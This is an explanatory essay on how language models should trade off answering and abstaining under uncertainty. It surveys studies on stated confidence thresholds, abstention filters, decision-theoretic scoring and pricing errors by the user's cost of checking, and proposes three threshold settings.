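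The two studies disagree about whether models respond to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues mostly used larger models than Wang and colleagues, and questions that were easier to state, though not necessarily to answer. Their prompts also offered credit for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues' prompts threatened a penalty for wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues got similar scores when they tried penalties on a small scale, so the wording is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Both studies found that models answered far too often at high thresholds.

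### Training a model or adding a filter

Perhaps models need training to follow a threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two kinds of training using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model with public weights. In the first, they rewarded the model according to the requested threshold, so that it would learn when to say "IDK". In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The system shows the answer only if that estimate is above the threshold.

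Terven and colleagues trained the filter on 8,000 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and calibrated its estimates on 500 more questions. They tested everything at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which they hadn't used to train the first method.

Without training, the model answered 79% of new trivia questions even though the instructions stated the threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Training reduced both numbers, but the threshold had little effect on how often the trained models answered. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by only two percentage points for a model trained on varying thresholds, and changed by about as much for a version always trained with the same penalty.

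The filter responded much more strongly, letting through about 41% of answers at a threshold of 0.65 and 21% at 0.85. The next table compares its error rates with the highest rate each threshold allows. NQ-Open is a second set of questions, which people originally typed into a search engine.

| Threshold | Errors allowed | Errors on TriviaQA | Errors on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16% | 46% |
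| 0.85 | 15% | 11% | 34% |

The filter stayed within both limits on the kind of question it had trained on, but it broke both on the other kind, where always abstaining would have scored better.

Automatic grading overcounts errors because it marks an answer wrong unless it matches a stored one. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Even after Terven and colleagues corrected those cases, the filter had no demonstrable advantage over abstaining on NQ-Open. The study covers one small model, and larger ones may learn more from training, but the results suggest testing a filter on each kind of request before relying on it.

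A filter can also act before the answer is complete. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a model's internal state as it works on a mathematics problem and estimate the chance that its final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops and the system turns to a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model. They set the threshold to the value of the fallback on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, which equals 1 − s/M.

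On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it gave up on 90% of them, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for other methods of choosing which problems to give up on. Giving up saves computing time, but the user could also learn sooner from the same estimate that they need the fallback.

### A score for every threshold at once

A chatbot faces many different thresholds, so testing it at one or two of them gives little information about its usefulness. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, propose a single measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and the score is calculated for imagined users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each user accepts the answer only if p reaches their threshold t. Those who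 accept it gain one point if it is right and lose t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong.

Adding this up over all thresholds gives a score of p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores −1.4. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −3.6. Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected score by stating its true confidence.

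All twelve models tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, one of three sets of questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored −5.06 with 12% of answers right, while the open-weight model GPT-oss scored 0.57 with 75% right.

Asking Llama 3.3 70B for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most likely one, raised its score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting its confidence using past results raised the score to 0.02. A model that always abstains scores zero, so the corrected model was barely more useful on these questions than one that never answers.

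The assumption that all thresholds are equally common also matters. Of the four requests in the first table, one has a threshold near 0, one near 0.5, and two above 0.96. A score for a chatbot that mostly gets legal and medical questions needs to give more weight to high thresholds. Wu and colleagues offer a version with adjustable weights for such cases.

### Nobody varies the cost of checking

These studies of stated thresholds all vary the penalty for an error or the confidence required. None varies how easily the user could check the answer, and perhaps no published experiment does. Hajihashemi and Shen come close with a system that chooses among automatic checkers with different costs. But the system chooses after the model has answered, so the cost of checking doesn't affect whether the model guesses.

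Such an experiment would not need a new scoring method. A user who checks gains s − c from a right answer and loses c + (1 − k)(M − s) from a wrong one. Dividing the loss by the gain gives L, the penalty per unit of gain that leads to the same threshold.

| Request | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|
| Film title | 0.03 |
| Text-matching pattern | 1.1 |
| Court case | 32 |
| Drug dose | 166 |

An experimenter could therefore ask the same question in two versions. One would state the penalty, and the other would say that the user can check an answer in half a minute but would need twenty minutes to find it alone. A model that understands the situation should answer about equally often in both. If it responded only to the stated penalty, it could follow a threshold but not work one out.

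Real users would not state a confidence threshold or a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests that don't state their scoring rules could measure how well models judge the severity of errors for themselves.

### Guessing the user's situation

A model often has some evidence about c and k. Suppose four people ask for the same text-matching pattern, with s = 15 and M = 300 in each case.

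| Where the request comes from | c | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding tool in which the model can run the tests itself | 0 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| A programmer who will run prepared tests | 1 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| A programmer who will try it on a few lines | 2 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
| An automated system that applies the pattern to customer records | – | 0 | 0.95 |

In the coding tool, the model can run the tests first and show only a pattern that passes, so it doesn't need to estimate how the user will check. If a pattern was 52% likely to be right, passing raises that to about 96%, which is high enough to use it without another check.

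In the automated system, no person reads the answer before it takes effect, so the threshold for unchecked answers applies. M may also be higher there, since one wrong pattern can damage thousands of records. A spoken answer to a driver is similar, because the driver can't open a link or compare a number with a document.

The wording of a question also suggests whether the user can and will check the answer. Someone who asks "What was that film where..." will recognize the title. Someone who uploads a contract and asks about its notice periods has the source at hand, and the model can make checking quicker by pointing to the clause. Someone who needs a figure to put on a sign this afternoon probably won't check it.

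The user's expertise is harder to judge. Technical vocabulary suggests that a person can follow the answer, but someone can ask a fluent question about a contract without knowing which clauses a court would enforce. Users can also say what they are able to check. We should usually believe them if they alone would bear the loss from an error, since they gain little by exaggerating. We have less reason to believe them when the loss would fall on someone else, like the letting agent's tenant.

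If the model can't tell whether a programmer will test its guess, it risks either withholding a useful guess or offering a harmful one. Suppose it has a pattern that is 80% likely to be right. On average, a programmer who tests the pattern gains about 8 minutes, and one who uses it untested loses 45. The model should therefore assume that its guess won't be tested unless it has good reason to think otherwise.

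The model can also ask, "Do you have examples to test this on?" Suppose that half of the people making this request have tests, and that answering the question takes ten seconds. A model that asks, and then gives the pattern only to those who have tests, saves an average of nearly 4 minutes per request. Giving the pattern to everyone would lose an average of 18 minutes. Asking makes sense only when the answer would change what the model does, which is when p lies between the two thresholds, here 0.52 and 0.95.

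### What developers tell their models

Developers could put such rules into the guidelines they write for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the version of 18 December 2025 gives only a vague ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

The ranking means that s is greater than zero and M is greater than s, so the threshold for a user who doesn't check lies between 0 and 1. This rules out always answering and always abstaining, but no threshold in between. The same ranking applies to both the film and the lift.

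A ranking also treats all wrong answers alike. A guideline would be more useful if it separated errors the user will catch from errors they won't, and it would need no numbers. For example, the model could offer a guess and explain how to test it when the user can do so quickly, and otherwise hold back unless it is nearly certain.

### Pricing errors in dollars

Organizations that use models in their own products know more about their users and can set actual prices. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes that these organizations put a dollar price on an error, a minute's delay and an abstention, then choose the model with the lowest total cost, including the cost of running it. The price of an error is what the organization would pay to avoid one. In the paper's examples, an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, while one in an online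 shop's search results might cost $1.

The price of an error corresponds to M and the price of an abstention to s, so the threshold is again 1 − s/M. Dollars are more convenient when an error costs the organization money and an abstention takes an employee's time.

Zellinger and Thomson also show how to estimate the price of an error, using a wrong medical diagnosis as an example. They assume that a lawsuit costs about $500,000, that a doctor faces one for every 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of the lawsuits follow a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong. With those figures, one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the price of an error is $333. Elsewhere in the paper they put it at about $1,000.

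If an abstention means a referral that costs $50, the threshold is 0.85 with the first price and 0.95 with the second, so the share of errors the organization would tolerate falls from 15% to 5%. Both prices count only what errors cost the doctor. The other 1,499 patients with a wrong diagnosis may be seriously harmed without suing anyone, and M would be much larger if it included their losses. Employees check too little for the same reason, since the person who decides is not the one who bears the losses.

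In their main experiments, Zellinger and Thomson varied the prices of errors and delay but not of abstention. They gave six models difficult mathematics problems and compared *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, with cheaper ones that don't. If delay costs nothing, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than a few cents, though the paper gives the break-even point as one cent in one place and 20 cents in another. They conclude that organizations should usually pay for the most powerful model, because errors cost so much more than running it.

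Their prices leave out the cost of checking, which is easy to add. If the user checks every answer, each answer costs an extra c. The price of an error falls from M to ks + (1 − k)M, because the user catches a share k of the errors and pays only s, the price of the fallback, for each of those. If the programmer's time costs $30 an hour, an error in the text-matching pattern costs $150 without tests and about $15 with them. Running the tests adds 50 cents to the cost of each answer.

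Their advice about which model to use still holds. A user who catches a wrong film title still has to search for 20 minutes, which is worth $10 at the same rate and is far above the break-even point. So easy checking is a reason to let a model guess more freely, but not a reason to use a weaker one.

### The case for one cautious default

Because setting thresholds task by task is hard, a developer might reasonably prefer a single high threshold, say 0.9, for every task. Models respond weakly to stated thresholds, and nobody has shown that they can infer the right one from context. A model that lowers its threshold whenever a user seems able to check will sometimes be wrong about the user, and the resulting errors will go unnoticed. With a single threshold, users would also know what to expect, since every answer would have met the same standard. A developer can also test a model much more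 thoroughly at one threshold than at fifty.

A model can also always abstain when it is uncertain, which is why Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's post, reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

But an abstention takes up the user's time whenever the fallback does. With a default threshold of 0.9, a model that is 70% sure of a film title withholds it, although giving it would save the user 13.5 minutes on average. At the same confidence, the model also withholds a pattern that would save a programmer who has tests about 5 minutes. Over millions of requests a day, this adds up to a lot of lost time that a count of errors doesn't include.

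The default is still too low where caution matters most. A model that is 92% sure of a drug dose would state it, leaving the user worse off by an average of 740 minutes, or about 12 hours. The default would have to be 0.994 to be safe for that request too, and the model would then abstain on nearly everything.

A developer can get most of the benefit with three settings instead of one:

- *Quick and thorough check:* the model answers above 0.1 and says how to check. This covers the film and the name of the half-remembered case.
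- *Quick check that misses some errors, with moderate losses:* the model answers above 0.5 and says what the check might miss. This covers the pattern.
- *No good check, or high stakes:* the model answers only if it is nearly certain, and otherwise points to the best fallback. This covers the court case and the dose.

A rough threshold does little harm because an answer close to the threshold is worth about as much as an abstention. Using 0.1 instead of 0.025 for the film withholds only guesses that would have saved less than two minutes each. Using 0.5 instead of 0.52 for the pattern lets through a few guesses that lose the programmer less than a minute on average.

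Putting a request in the wrong group does more damage, especially when that group is too lenient. If the model treats the dose request like the pattern request and answers at 60% confidence, the user loses about 66 hours on average. If it treats the film request like the dose request and withholds a title it is 70% sure of, the user loses 13.5 minutes. So when the model can't tell which of two groups a request belongs to, it should use the stricter one.

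Having only three settings also makes testing manageable. The developer can measure how often answers are right in each group, as Terven and colleagues did at two thresholds, and repeat the test for each kind of question. The developer also needs a separate test of how well the model sorts requests into groups. For this, people label a sample of real requests by how the user could check the answer, and the developer counts how often the model chooses a more lenient group than the labelers did.
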